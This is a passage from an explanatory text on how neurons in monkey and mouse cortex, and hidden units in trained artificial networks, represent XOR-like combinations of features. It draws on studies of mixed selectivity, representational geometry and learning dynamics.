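The measure of interaction used for the random hidden units in the previous section also applies here. Adding the rates for blue squares and green diamonds and subtracting the other two rates gives 0 for neurons A and B and 15 for C. A linear readout can therefore compute XOR from the three neurons only because of C.

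In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analyzed prefrontal recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. The responses looked disordered because each neuron mixed several aspects of the task in its own way. They argued that this diversity is useful because varied nonlinear mixing works like a random hidden layer. A downstream neuron can learn almost any rule about the task conditions, and later switch to another, while the prefrontal code stays the same. They also found that the code had fewer dimensions on trials where the monkeys made mistakes.

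### Shattering dimensionality and cross-condition generalization

Shattering dimensionality measures how many rules a code supports. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) define it as the average accuracy of a linear readout over every way to divide the conditions into two equal groups. Four conditions allow three divisions: by color, by shape and by XOR. Eight conditions, from three features with two values each, allow 35.

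If neurons only add up the separate effects of three features, the eight conditions lie at the corners of a box. A plane can then correctly separate the conditions in only 7 of the 35 possible divisions into two groups of four. Three of these divisions split the conditions by a single feature, and the other four each separate one corner and its three neighbors from the rest. The remaining 28 require an interaction between features.

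A code that supports every division of the conditions may still generalize poorly to new situations. Cross-condition generalization measures this by training a readout under some conditions and testing it under others. For example, a readout could be trained to tell blue from green using only squares and then tested on diamonds. Ordinary tests hold out some trials from every condition, so they check only whether the readout is robust to noise.

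A small calculation shows how the two measures can conflict. In this example, each condition has three coordinates, which are color (+1 for blue, −1 for green), shape (+1 for square, −1 for diamond), and h times their product, where h is the strength of the interaction relative to the separate features. The blue square is at (1, 1, h) and the green square at (−1, 1, −h), so a color readout trained on squares learns weights proportional to (1, 0, h). With those weights, it computes 1 − h² for the blue diamond, at (1, −1, −h), and −(1 − h²) for the green diamond. It therefore classifies both diamonds correctly if h is below 1, outputs zero for both if h is 1, and misclassifies both if h is above 1.

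The same calculation for XOR, and for a code that contains only the interaction, gives these results in the absence of noise:

| Code | Color and shape readable | XOR readable | Color readout trained on squares, tested on diamonds | XOR readout trained on blue, tested on green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features only (h = 0) | yes | no | right | wrong |
| Weak interaction (h = 0.3) | yes | yes | right | wrong |
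| Equal strengths (h = 1) | yes | yes | chance | chance |
| Interaction only | no | yes | wrong | right |

The code with a weak interaction supports all three divisions and still generalizes for color and shape. As Bernardi and colleagues point out, a code can therefore have high shattering dimensionality and generalize well. Separating the two XOR groups reliably requires low noise, however, because with h = 0.3 they are much closer together than the two colors.

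### What trained monkeys' neurons look like

Bernardi and colleagues measured both quantities in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four pictures and had to release a button or keep holding it. After every 50 to 70 trials, the correct action for each picture reversed without warning. The correct action was therefore an XOR of the picture's group and the current context, and the monkey had to infer the context from recent outcomes. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two frontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex.

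In the period after a picture appeared, accuracy averaged over all 35 divisions was 0.88 or 0.89 in each area, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Readouts for the monkey's action and for the expected reward also generalized across conditions. A simulated code made only of separate features, tuned to generalize equally well, had clearly lower shattering dimensionality. The real code therefore resembled the one with a weak interaction in the table above.

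After the picture appeared, a readout could identify the context from dorsolateral prefrontal neurons about 90% of the time, but it generalized no better than chance. Just before the picture appeared, the context code generalized in all three areas. On error trials, this generalization fell by 0.07 to 0.11, while ordinary decoding did not change significantly. Generalization thus appears to track something that matters for behavior, but this correlation doesn't establish that the geometry prevents errors.

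Recording began only after the monkeys had become proficient, so the results do not show whether the mixture of interactions and separate features existed before training or resulted from it.

### Recording from the first day of an XOR task

Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded prefrontal activity in two macaques from their first session with a new XOR rule. On each trial a blue or green circle appeared, and half a second later a square or diamond joined it. After another half second, the monkey received a reward for blue with a square or green with a diamond, but not for blue with a diamond or green with a square. Each shape was also either narrow or wide, which did not affect the reward, so there were eight conditions.

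The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the center of the screen. They could end a trial early by looking away, and with experience they increasingly did so on trials that would bring no reward. They also became worse at identifying unrewarded trials when the color had changed from the previous trial, but not when the shape had changed. Wójcik and colleagues infer that the monkeys came to use color as a cue for which shape would be rewarded, rather than memorizing the four combinations of color and shape.

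The researchers recorded 376 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex, 146 from one monkey and 230 from the other. They moved the electrodes before every session to sample new neurons. They divided each monkey's sessions into four learning stages and pooled the two monkeys' neurons within each stage.

### The random and minimal models

For each neuron, Wójcik and colleagues fitted a regression with three coefficients: how strongly its firing depended on color, on shape and on their interaction. A neuron is then a point in a three-dimensional space, and a population is a cloud of points. They compared the observed cloud with two models:

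- In the random model, the three coefficients come independently from the same bell curve. Color, shape and XOR are equally strong across the population, as in the code with h = 1, and a readout can recover all three.
- In the minimal model, only the interaction coefficient differs from zero. A readout can recover XOR, which predicts the reward, but neither color nor shape.

Neurons in the minimal model still have nonlinear mixed selectivity, because their response to a color depends on the shape. The models differ in how many things the population represents besides the combination that matters. A population that shifts from the random to the minimal model therefore represents fewer things but keeps its mixed selectivity.

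The random and minimal models both support a perfect XOR readout, but they differ in cross-condition generalization. An XOR readout trained on blue trials and tested on green ones performs at chance in the random model and perfectly in the minimal model.

### What changed over the four stages

The table compares the earliest and latest stages. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if neurons from the two stages did not differ.

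| Measure | Change from stage 1 to stage 4 | P |
|---|---|---|
| Color decoding | fell | 0.029 |
| Shape decoding | fell | below 0.001 |
| Width decoding | fell | 0.032 |
| XOR decoding | no significant change | 0.813 |
| Average decoding over all 35 divisions | fell | 0.01 |
| Share of variance on the first principal component | rose from 0.466 to 0.581 | below 0.05 |

The first principal component is the direction along which the average responses to the conditions differ most. For this analysis the researchers pooled narrow and wide shapes, leaving four conditions, whose averages can differ along at most three directions. The first component would account for a third of the variance if all three directions were equally strong, and for all of it if only XOR remained. Its share rose to 0.581, leaving about 42% of the variance in other directions, so the code moved toward the minimal model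 without reaching it.

The regression coefficients changed in the same way. In stage 1, the researchers could not distinguish the distribution of coefficients across neurons from the random model. By stage 3, it had moved significantly away from that model and toward the minimal one, and the shift was stronger in stage 4. The XOR readout also generalized much better across conditions.

Wójcik and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex at first works like a reservoir, whose varied responses let an animal explore possible rules before connections change much. Later learning would remove the responses that aren't needed to apply the rule.

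### Was XOR there from the start?

XOR decoding held steady in the four-stage analysis, but an earlier analysis of the same 376 neurons found that it rose. *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations* (Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues, 2025) divided the sessions into two halves and found that XOR decoding rose significantly from the first half to the second while the shape was on the screen. The fall in shape decoding was not significant. Both analyses found that width decoding fell. If XOR decoding did hold steady throughout, random mixing may have supplied the interaction before the monkeys learned anything, and learning may only have removed other signals.

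Two teams with largely the same members thus reached different conclusions about whether learning increased the XOR signal. They divided the sessions differently and used different statistical tests, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The claim that irrelevant information fades is better supported.

Neither analysis isolates prefrontal activity from before learning began. Stage 1 contained the first five sessions of one monkey and the first three of the other, or roughly 9,500 and 2,500 trials at the average number of usable trials per session. The monkeys could have learned part of the rule in that many trials. Comparing Stage 1 with recordings from the same task before any reward depended on XOR would separate random mixing from early learning.

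The signal might also come from reward expectation. In this task, XOR is true exactly when a reward is coming, so neurons that respond to an expected reward would look like XOR neurons. Wójcik and colleagues acknowledged this and reanalyzed older recordings from four monkeys that had to report whether two shapes shown in sequence were the same. This judgment is also an XOR, but correct answers of both kinds earned a reward. Activity again shifted toward the minimal model after training on the rule. The recordings before training were made during passive viewing, though, so part of the change might reflect doing a task rather than knowing its rule.

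### Transfer to new colors

Wójcik and colleagues also tested whether the learned code would extend to new stimuli. They added two colors, pink and khaki, and mixed them at random with the old ones. The shapes stayed the same, and one new color followed the same rule as blue while the other followed the same rule as green. The monkeys learned the pattern faster this time. In their first three sessions with the new colors, they ended unrewarded trials more selectively than in their first three sessions with the old ones.

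This part of the study yielded another 356 neurons. The researchers looked at activity while only the color was on the screen. The monkey could not yet predict the reward then, because the shape had not appeared, so reward expectation could not explain what they found. The four colors differ in three ways at this point:

- context, meaning which shape will bring a reward
- set, meaning whether the color is old or new
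- the XOR of context and set

Only the context matters for the reward here, so the XOR is irrelevant. With learning, decoding of both the set and this XOR fell, while context decoding held steady. The prefrontal code therefore kept whatever predicted the outcome, rather than coming to favor interactions in general. The predictor was an interaction when the shape was visible and a simple grouping of colors when it was not.

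Neural activity approached the minimal model less directly than in the original task. In stage 1, many neurons distinguished old colors from new ones, which Wójcik and colleagues interpret as a response to novelty. Population activity looked random in stage 2 and moved toward the minimal model in stages 3 and 4.

Learning also aligned the codes for the old and new colors. In stage 1, a neuron's preference between blue and green did not correlate significantly with its preference between pink and khaki (r = −0.15). By stage 4 the correlation was 0.37, and a context decoder trained on one pair of colors worked nearly as well on the other pair as a decoder trained on both. Ordinary context decoding was equally good at both stages, so the neurons already encoded context in stage 1 and only the arrangement of that information changed. The correlation for shape preferences rose from 0.15 to 0.48.

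The XOR of color and shape transferred to the new colors almost at once, and further learning did not improve the transfer. Wójcik and colleagues attribute this to the shapes, which stayed the same. Reward expectation could also explain it, since a general signal that reward is coming would apply to the new colors as soon as the monkeys could predict their outcomes. The alignment of context is stronger evidence for an abstract code because it arose before the monkeys could predict the reward.

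### Why would a brain drop color and shape?

One reason may be that firing uses energy. If a neuron's response is a × color + b × shape + c × XOR, with each variable coded as +1 or −1, its average squared activity over the four conditions is a² + b² + c². A readout that predicts the reward uses only c. By this measure, a neuron with coefficients (1, 1, 1) uses three times as much energy as one with (0, 0, 1) without improving the readout. Wójcik and colleagues proved that the minimal model makes XOR as readable as possible at the lowest total activity.

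They also trained artificial networks with one layer of 400 units to predict the reward. Networks trained without a penalty on activity ended up with randomly mixed selectivity, while those trained with a strong penalty converged on the minimal model. The researchers supplied the XOR as an input alongside color and shape, so these networks show which information a system discards when activity is penalized, but not how it computes XOR.

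Stroud and colleagues trained networks to compute XOR. Each network had 50 units that feed back to one another and received color, shape and width as they appeared during a trial. The researchers trained ten networks at each of 25 combinations of noise level and activity penalty. Nearly all learned the task, but they differed in what else they represented. With little noise and a low penalty, both width and the early color signal remained easy to read out. With moderate noise and a moderate penalty, width became hard to read out and color was weak until the shape appeared.

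These networks still needed color later, so they could not block it. When color arrived, it pushed the units' totals below zero, where a unit's output is zero. The totals still carried the color information, which affected the units' responses once the shape arrived. The monkeys' firing rates similarly fell over learning, and afterwards a color no longer raised them significantly above their level before the trial's stimuli. Wójcik and colleagues could not have seen these changes, because they rescaled each neuron's firing rates within its session.

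The match with the monkeys is suggestive, but it depends on the networks' settings. Networks with moderate noise and energy cost resembled the recordings best. Those that started with large random input weights changed little during learning, and those that started with zero input weights mostly gained information instead of losing it. Energy cost is therefore one plausible explanation for the loss of irrelevant information, along with noise and the starting state of the circuit.

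### How far two monkeys can take the argument

The statistical tests shuffled neurons rather than animals, so a small P value indicates that another sample of neurons from these monkeys would probably show the same change. It is little evidence of how much monkeys differ from one another. The reanalysis of four more animals helps address this limitation.

Because each session sampled new neurons, the researchers could not observe an individual neuron's response changing. Electrode depth may also have differed between stages. The researchers advanced the electrodes by at least 62.5 micrometers before each session, so over one monkey's 17 sessions they moved at least a millimeter deeper. Neurons at different depths might respond differently even without learning. The experiment with new colors provides some evidence against this explanation, because the population looked random again in stage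 2 even though the electrodes had kept advancing. Recording the same neurons throughout would settle whether depth explains the differences between stages.

The monkeys viewed the stimuli passively and received the same rewards whether or not they learned the rule. The only behavioral evidence that they learned it is that they looked away on unrewarded trials. No one silenced the XOR neurons to test whether this behavior depended on them, so the study also does not establish that the monkeys used the XOR signal.

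### Why other studies find more mixing, or less

Bernardi and colleagues found high shattering dimensionality in thoroughly trained monkeys, which seems to contradict the shift toward a minimal code. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Bernardi's monkeys had to track a changing context, combine it with a picture, and choose an action, so several variables remained useful. In the color and shape task, a single rule held for weeks and width never mattered. Wójcik and colleagues also note that many earlier studies taught a task in parts or alternated between rules, which could encourage a richer code. Training the same monkeys on a different rule with the same colors and shapes would test this explanation, which predicts that color and shape will become easier to decode again.

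There is also a theoretical reason to expect mixing even when no rule needs it. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes protect information against noise whatever the task, and so should be common throughout the brain. On this view, a brain that kept only one useful combination would encode the other variables less reliably.

Estimates of how many neurons mix variables nonlinearly vary widely. In the simulated random network in *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9% of 1,000 units did so. In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested neurons in two monkeys trained to judge whether two spots appeared at the same place. They looked for neurons whose location preference depended on whether the spot came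 first or second, and found 35 among 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) and 29 among 654 posterior parietal neurons (4.4%).

Dang and colleagues' test had a 5% false alarm rate, so about 20 prefrontal and 33 parietal neurons would pass by chance. The observed parietal count is therefore not evidence of mixing, and the observed prefrontal count indicates a modest amount. Noisy recordings hide weak interactions, so the true share of mixing neurons could be higher, but these results give little support to the idea that the trained prefrontal cortex mixes inputs purely at random. Dang and colleagues also found that mixing grew within a session as the monkeys' performance improved. It did not differ appreciably between correct and mistaken trials, which conflicts with the link to errors that Rigotti and colleagues reported.

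In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons for flexible navigation decisions*, Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023) found that such neurons emerged with learning in mice. Each mouse ran down a virtual corridor with black or white walls and, after a delay, reached a junction with one black arm and one white arm. It had to turn toward the arm that matched the corridor walls, so the correct direction was an XOR of the remembered color and the arrangement of the arms. After two to four months of training, the mice chose correctly about 90% of the time.

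Neurons that combined the remembered color with the current view appeared across the back of the cortex, even in the primary visual area. They were more informative before correct choices than before mistakes. This is consistent with the macaque results, because the minimal model also consists of neurons that respond to the relevant combination.

Kira and colleagues also silenced parts of the cortex with light while the mice performed the task. Performance fell most when they silenced visual areas, the retrosplenial cortex or the posterior parietal cortex. The combination neurons were densest in the retrosplenial cortex but sparsest in the posterior parietal cortex, so an area can be necessary for an XOR task without containing many neurons that represent the XOR. Such an area may supply one of the inputs or help carry out the choice.

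## Why networks trained on the same XOR task form different hidden codes

The artificial networks in the previous section all learned XOR, but noise and the penalty on activity changed how much other information their hidden units represented. The code a network forms also depends on whether the inputs allow an easier way to get the answer, how hidden units respond to strong input, how many layers the network has and how training starts. Researchers can change these one at a time while keeping the task almost the same.

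### An extra input that gives the answer

In Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, the network receives the two XOR inputs and a third input that gives the answer by itself. Its size is Δ, and its sign matches the target:

| x₁ | x₂ | Third input | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −Δ | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | Δ | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | Δ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −Δ | −1 |

When Δ is 0, this is ordinary XOR. When Δ is above 0, however small, the two classes are linearly separable. The network had one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and very small starting weights. It could solve the task in two ways:

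- Two kinds of hidden unit respond only to the third input, one kind when it is positive and the other when it is negative.
- Four kinds of hidden unit each respond to a single pattern. This solution also works when Δ is 0.

For example, with Δ = 0.5, a unit with weights (1, −1, 0.5) has a total of 2.25 for the pattern (1, −1, 0.5). Its totals for the other three patterns are −1.75, −0.25 and −0.25, which the ReLU function turns into 0.

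### Which solution grows faster

As in sparse parity, a hidden unit's incoming weights at first grow toward the average of target times input over the patterns that activate the unit. The incoming and outgoing weights speed up each other's growth, so they grow exponentially at a rate proportional to the length of that average.

A unit that responds to the third input is active for both patterns with target 1, which are (1, −1, Δ) and (−1, 1, Δ). Their first two coordinates cancel, and dividing the sum by the four patterns leaves (0, 0, Δ/2), with length Δ/2. A unit that responds to one pattern has only a quarter of (1, −1, Δ), but nothing cancels, so the length is √(2 + Δ²)/4. The rates for several values of Δ are:

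| Δ | Units for the third input | Units for single patterns | Faster solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.354 | single patterns |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | single patterns |
| 0.82 | 0.408 | 0.408 | equal |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.433 | third input |

The crossover is at Δ = √(2/3). At Δ = 0.5, by the time the single-pattern units have grown a millionfold, the others have grown only ten-thousandfold. The faster units then fit the targets, which removes the error that would have made the slower ones grow. At Δ = 1, the slower units have grown about 160,000-fold by the time the faster ones have grown a millionfold, so the lead is smaller.

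Jarvis and colleagues calculated the loss curve for a network restricted to each solution and compared both with the loss curves of simulated ReLU networks. Across the values of Δ, the simulated curve followed that of the faster solution. This is good evidence for the explanation, although loss curves show only indirectly what individual units do. A network can therefore learn a nonlinear solution even when a linear one is available, as happens here for Δ between 0 and 0.82.

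Both solutions give the right answer on all four patterns, so accuracy cannot distinguish them, but reversing the third input would. For (1, −1) with Δ = 0.5, the reversal would change the output of a network that relies on the third input from 1 to −1. In a network with four single-pattern units, the output would fall to 0.56, which still has the right sign.

### The faster solution is also the cheaper one

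Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, reached the same threshold without considering learning speed. They calculated the smallest sum of squared weights with which each solution can produce outputs of 1 and −1. It is 4/Δ for the two third-input units and 8/√(2 + Δ²) for the four single-pattern units. At Δ = 0.5 these sums are 8 and 5.3, and at Δ = 1 they are 4 and 4.6.

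In both solutions, the weight penalty is exactly 2 divided by the growth rate, so the faster solution always has the smaller penalty in this task. The location of the switch therefore cannot show whether learning speed or a limit on the weights selected the solution. Speed is the better explanation for the simulations by Jarvis and colleagues, because their training minimized only the squared error. In a brain, where strong connections use energy, either explanation could apply.

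Learning speed can also produce mixed selectivity. In a larger task, Jarvis and colleagues trained a network to list the properties of objects in three contexts, where some of the properties depended on the context. The network's learning matched a model with one group of hidden units active in every context and three groups each active in two contexts. A group active in two contexts learns from more examples than a group active in one, although it also produces errors that the other groups must correct. This sharing increased with more contexts and more hidden layers.

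### Activation functions that keep or discard the inputs

When Δ is 1, the four patterns in the first table are equally far apart. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) varied the inputs between this arrangement and the flat XOR square, using a parameter δ that is 0 for the square and 1 for equidistant points. Each point was the center of a noisy cluster of inputs, and the network had one hidden layer.

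Researchers compared ReLU units with tanh units, whose S-shaped response levels off at −1 and 1. To describe a hidden code, they measured how similar the hidden units' activity was for each pair of inputs, then compared these similarities with those between the inputs themselves and between the correct answers.

| Inputs | Tanh network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Square (δ = 0) | code keeps the input structure | code keeps the input structure |
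| Between the two | code mostly reflects the answer once δ passes a small threshold | code moves gradually toward the answer |
| Equidistant (δ = 1) | code mostly reflects the answer | code reflects the answer but keeps much of the input structure |

With equidistant inputs, a linear readout could recover the XOR answer from both ReLU and tanh networks, along with the other two ways of dividing the four clusters into pairs. During training, the readout's accuracy on those other two divisions rose in ReLU networks and fell in tanh networks. Cross-condition generalization for the XOR answer was higher in the tanh networks.

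The difference comes from the slope of the activation function, because gradient descent multiplies each pattern's effect on a hidden unit by the slope at that unit's current total. Suppose that a unit raises the output, and that patterns A and B both have the answer 1. The unit's total is 2 for A and −0.2 for B:

| Activation function | Slope for A | Slope for B | Effect of the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
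| Tanh | 0.07 | 0.96 | mostly increases the response to B |
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | increases the response to A and ignores B |

A tanh unit reduces the difference between two patterns with the same answer, while a ReLU unit increases it. Across the layer, tanh units tend to develop the same preference for one answer over the other. ReLU units specialize in different patterns, depending on their random starting weights.

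Alleman and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the ReLU function. When they made its output level off at 1 for strong input, the networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting the function so that it was linear around zero had only a modest effect. These results are strong evidence that leveling off at both ends matters more than the shape of the response near the starting weights.

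More noise during training made tanh networks switch sharply to a code that kept the input structure, and the switch needed more noise when δ was larger. Convolutional networks trained on photographs differed in the same direction as the small networks, though the size of the difference varied.

### Where two explanations of ReLU codes conflict

With equidistant inputs, the growth rates in Jarvis and colleagues' work favor a ReLU code that contains only the answer, but the ReLU networks of Alleman and colleagues kept much more than the answer. One possible reason is that Alleman and colleagues fixed the output weights in their main experiments, which removes the feedback behind exponential growth. This cannot be the whole explanation, however, because they found essentially the same behavior with trainable output weights.

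The size of the starting weights may also matter. The two growth rates differ by only 15% at this point, so the weights must grow for a long time before the difference determines the outcome. Training ReLU networks on equidistant inputs with smaller and smaller starting weights would show whether the code gradually loses its input structure.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a more general theory of how inputs and targets shape a code. Their networks learn about two features, such as shape and color, from inputs that may already contain an interaction between them. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the strength of the interaction in the final code, relative to a feature, is the geometric mean of its relative strengths in the inputs and in the targets. If the targets contain no interaction, the final code contains none either, even if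 the inputs do.

S-shaped units behave almost the same way. With ReLU units, the code loses the interaction completely only if the interaction is no stronger than the features in the inputs. So in the theory, as in Alleman and colleagues' work, ReLU codes depend more on the inputs and less on the targets. The theory applies to very wide networks whose readout is always optimal, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size in a small network.

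### Why one hidden layer cannot reduce XOR to its answer

Both kinds of network kept the input structure when the inputs formed a plain XOR square. A single hidden layer cannot discard that structure for these inputs.

Suppose a hidden unit's output never falls as its weighted total rises. Suppose also that it gives the same output for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the same output for (0, 1) and (1, 0). As in the proof that XOR is not linearly separable, both pairs have the same average weighted total. Since the unit gives the same output for both totals in a pair, it must also give that output at their average. The two pairs share that average, so the unit gives the same output for all four patterns and carries no information about the input.

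One hidden layer can merge one of the two pairs of inputs that share an output, as the network with NAND and OR units does. A second hidden layer can then merge the other pair.

Depth should therefore bring a code closer to the targets. Alleman and colleagues found this in networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers, where later layers resembled the targets more and the inputs less. The theory of Yang and colleagues gives a similar result for linear networks with L hidden layers. In the last hidden layer, the geometric mean gives the targets a weight of L/(L + 1) and the inputs a weight of 1/(L + 1). The weights are equal with one hidden layer, and the targets have a weight of 3/4 with three. So a comparison between two networks, or between a network and a brain area, can depend on which layers the researcher chose.

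### XOR of two angles

*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025) separates the work of different layers by making the XOR inputs continuous. Each input is an angle, given to the network as its sine and cosine. An angle between 0° and 180° counts as true and any other angle as false, and the target is the XOR of the two truth values. The network must therefore determine which half of the circle each angle is in and combine the results.

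They measured how far the hidden activity moves when one angle changes slightly. For one unit, this sensitivity is the square of the slope of its response to that angle, and for a layer, it is the sum of these squares over the units. A related number is found by multiplying each unit's slopes for the two angles and summing the products over the units. It is zero when the two angles move the activity in perpendicular directions. Mathematicians call the table of these numbers a pullback metric.

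A unit that computes tanh(3 sin θ) illustrates the measure, with θ in radians for the slope:

| Angle θ | Response | Squared slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 9 |
| 45° | 0.97 | 0.014 |
| 90° | 0.995 | 0 |

The unit's output changes sharply with angle at 0°, one edge of the half-circle from 0° to 180°, and barely changes well inside it, so the unit converts a continuous angle into a nearly binary value.

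In a network with two hidden layers, the first layer was most sensitive around the category boundaries of each angle. It sorted each angle into a category, and the later part of the network applied XOR to the results. A network with one hidden layer performed about as well, but its sensitivity rose and fell around the boundaries in a more complicated pattern. Some of its hidden units had to respond to both angles, because a weighted sum of units that each respond to one angle cannot include the interaction between angles that XOR requires. The same layer therefore did the sorting and part of the XOR.

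Comparing logic gates helps to identify what each layer does. With XOR, the answer flips whenever either angle crosses a boundary, so a layer that responds to the inputs is sensitive in the same places as one that responds to the answer. With AND, crossing a boundary changes the answer only when the other angle is true. Brandon and colleagues also trained networks on AND and OR, and found that the hidden layers were sensitive at the input boundaries, while the output was sensitive only where the answer changed.

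### Starting weights and angles left out of training

Brandon and colleagues also trained networks with 100 hidden units on XOR while leaving out a block of angle combinations. Networks that started with small weights gave correct answers for the missing block, but those that started with large weights did not.

The results differed because the hidden units used different inputs. Only the sign of the sine matters for the answer, and the networks with small starting weights learned to ignore the cosine. Angles of 60° and 120° have the same sine, so these networks respond to both in the same way, and training on one covers the other. The networks with large starting weights kept nearly random combinations of all four inputs, much like the fixed random layers discussed earlier, so nothing made them respond to the missing angles as they did to the trained angles with the same sine.

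Adding noise to the angles during training also changed the code. Sensitivity became lower and less concentrated at the boundaries, and the outputs there moved toward 0.5. In a simplified version of the task, these outputs closely matched the correct probabilities given the noise. A smoother code can therefore reflect uncertainty about the inputs rather than incomplete learning.

### What the code tells us about the task

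Even the random starting weights alone can change the code. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU hidden units on the four XOR patterns. The runs differed only in their random start, and 296 of them reached almost zero error. These 296 networks fell into six types, and the two most common types have these hidden codes after rescaling:

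| Input | XOR | Code in 83 networks | Code in 88 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1.41) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| (1, −1) | 1 | (0, 1.41) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | (1.41, 0) | (0, 0) |

The first type merges the two patterns whose answer is 0, and the second merges the two whose answer is 1. Each of the other four types also merges one of these pairs, so the successful networks fall into two families of 140 and 156. The patterns of similarity in the two families were nearly uncorrelated, even though every network solved the same task.

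Two networks can have different hidden codes even when they give identical outputs for every input. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10, and dividing its output weight by 10, leaves the network's output unchanged. But the unit's activity becomes ten times as large, which gives it much more influence on many measures of similarity between codes. Adding units with an output weight of zero also changes the code without affecting the output. Theiss and colleagues proved that enough changes of this kind can make a ReLU network's code correlate almost perfectly with the code of a ReLU network that computes a different function.

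Limiting the weights removes much of this freedom. Theiss and colleagues showed that, within each of the six types, all versions with the smallest sum of squared weights have the same pattern of similarities, however many hidden units they have. In those versions, a unit's share of the code depends on its contribution to the output. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) found, mainly in linear networks, that networks that tolerate noise in their weights must also use codes specific to the task. Networks that tolerate noise in their inputs or have low error on new examples need not use such codes.

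A plain XOR task therefore determines only a few properties of the first hidden layer. If a linear readout can recover XOR from that layer, its code contains an interaction between the inputs and merges at most one of the two pairs of patterns that share an answer. The task does not determine which pair, if any, the code merges, or how easily a readout can recover the separate inputs.

The loss of color and shape information in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex could therefore have two explanations. A penalty on activity can produce such a loss, but so can units whose output levels off at both high and low input, if the inputs to those units already make the answer linearly separable. Measuring how strongly the inputs to prefrontal cortex already encode the combination of color and shape would help distinguish them.

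## What happens when a network learns an easy feature and a parity feature together

The XOR networks in the previous section gave a single answer to each input, so their hidden units supported only one task. Most networks compute several things from the same input, and one hidden layer has to represent them all. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes networks that learned an easy feature and a hard one at the same time. The networks got both right on new inputs, but their hidden representations mostly reflected the easy one.

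### One copied bit and the parity of four others

In the basic experiment, the input is 32 random bits. One output must copy one bit, and the other must give the parity of four other bits. The remaining bits are irrelevant. Lampinen and colleagues used gradient descent on 4,096 examples to train a network with four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. An appendix lists 64 input bits instead of 32. According to the appendix, the copied bit appeared on four input units to match the four inputs of the parity. Using a single input unit gave a similar result with a slightly smaller difference.

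The network learned to copy the bit almost at once. It learned the parity much later, as the weak gradient signal for sparse parity would suggest, but by the end of training it got both outputs right on every test input. Each output is a linear readout of the last hidden layer, so by that layer the parity could be read out linearly, just like the copied bit.

### How much of the hidden code each feature explains

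Lampinen and colleagues measured the strength of a feature by the variance it explains. For each input, the last hidden layer produces a list h of 64 activity values. A linear regression predicts this list from the feature alone. For a feature with two values, the best prediction ĥ is simply the average activity over all inputs that share the feature's value. With h̄ as the average over all inputs, and ‖·‖² as the sum of the squared entries of a list, the measure is

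variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The measure is 1 if the feature fully determines the activity and about 0 if the two have no linear relation. The researchers fitted the regression on one set of inputs and calculated the measure on another.

Suppose only two hidden units vary. The first is 3 or −3 depending on the copied bit, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the parity. The total variance is 9 + 1 = 10, so the copied bit explains 90% and the parity 10%. Thresholding the corresponding unit at 0 recovers either feature perfectly, so a feature can explain little of the variance and still be fully available to the output.

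*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the copied bit explained over 50% of the variance in the trained network, and the parity around 5%. The variance due to the copied bit kept growing long after the network had learned to copy it, and grew fastest while accuracy on parity was improving. This may be because the units that ended up carrying most of the parity signal had started out responding most strongly to the copied bit, and that response also grew as the network learned parity. At the end of training, most of these units still carried more information about the copied bit than about parity.

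### Why the parity explains so little

One possible cause is that the network learns the copied bit first. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training some networks on parity alone until they learned it, then adding the copied bit. This narrowed the gap, but the copied bit soon overtook the parity and still dominated at the end. Training on the copied bit first changed little, because the network learns it first anyway.

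Another possible cause is the variety of hidden codes for XOR, which the previous section described. Here are two that need only a pair of hidden units:

- OR and not AND: one unit computes x₁ OR x₂, another computes x₁ AND x₂, and the output subtracts the second from the first.
- Either one alone: one unit detects "x₁ but not x₂", another detects "x₂ but not x₁", and the output adds them.

| Input | XOR | Code with OR and AND units | Code with "one alone" units |
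|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

XOR explains only a third of the variance in each of these codes, even though the units only compute XOR. In the code with OR and AND units, the other two thirds comes from the difference between (0, 0) and (1, 1), which does not affect the output. In contrast, a bit explains all the variance of a unit that copies it. Measuring only the final XOR value therefore misses most of the variance in the activity that computes it.

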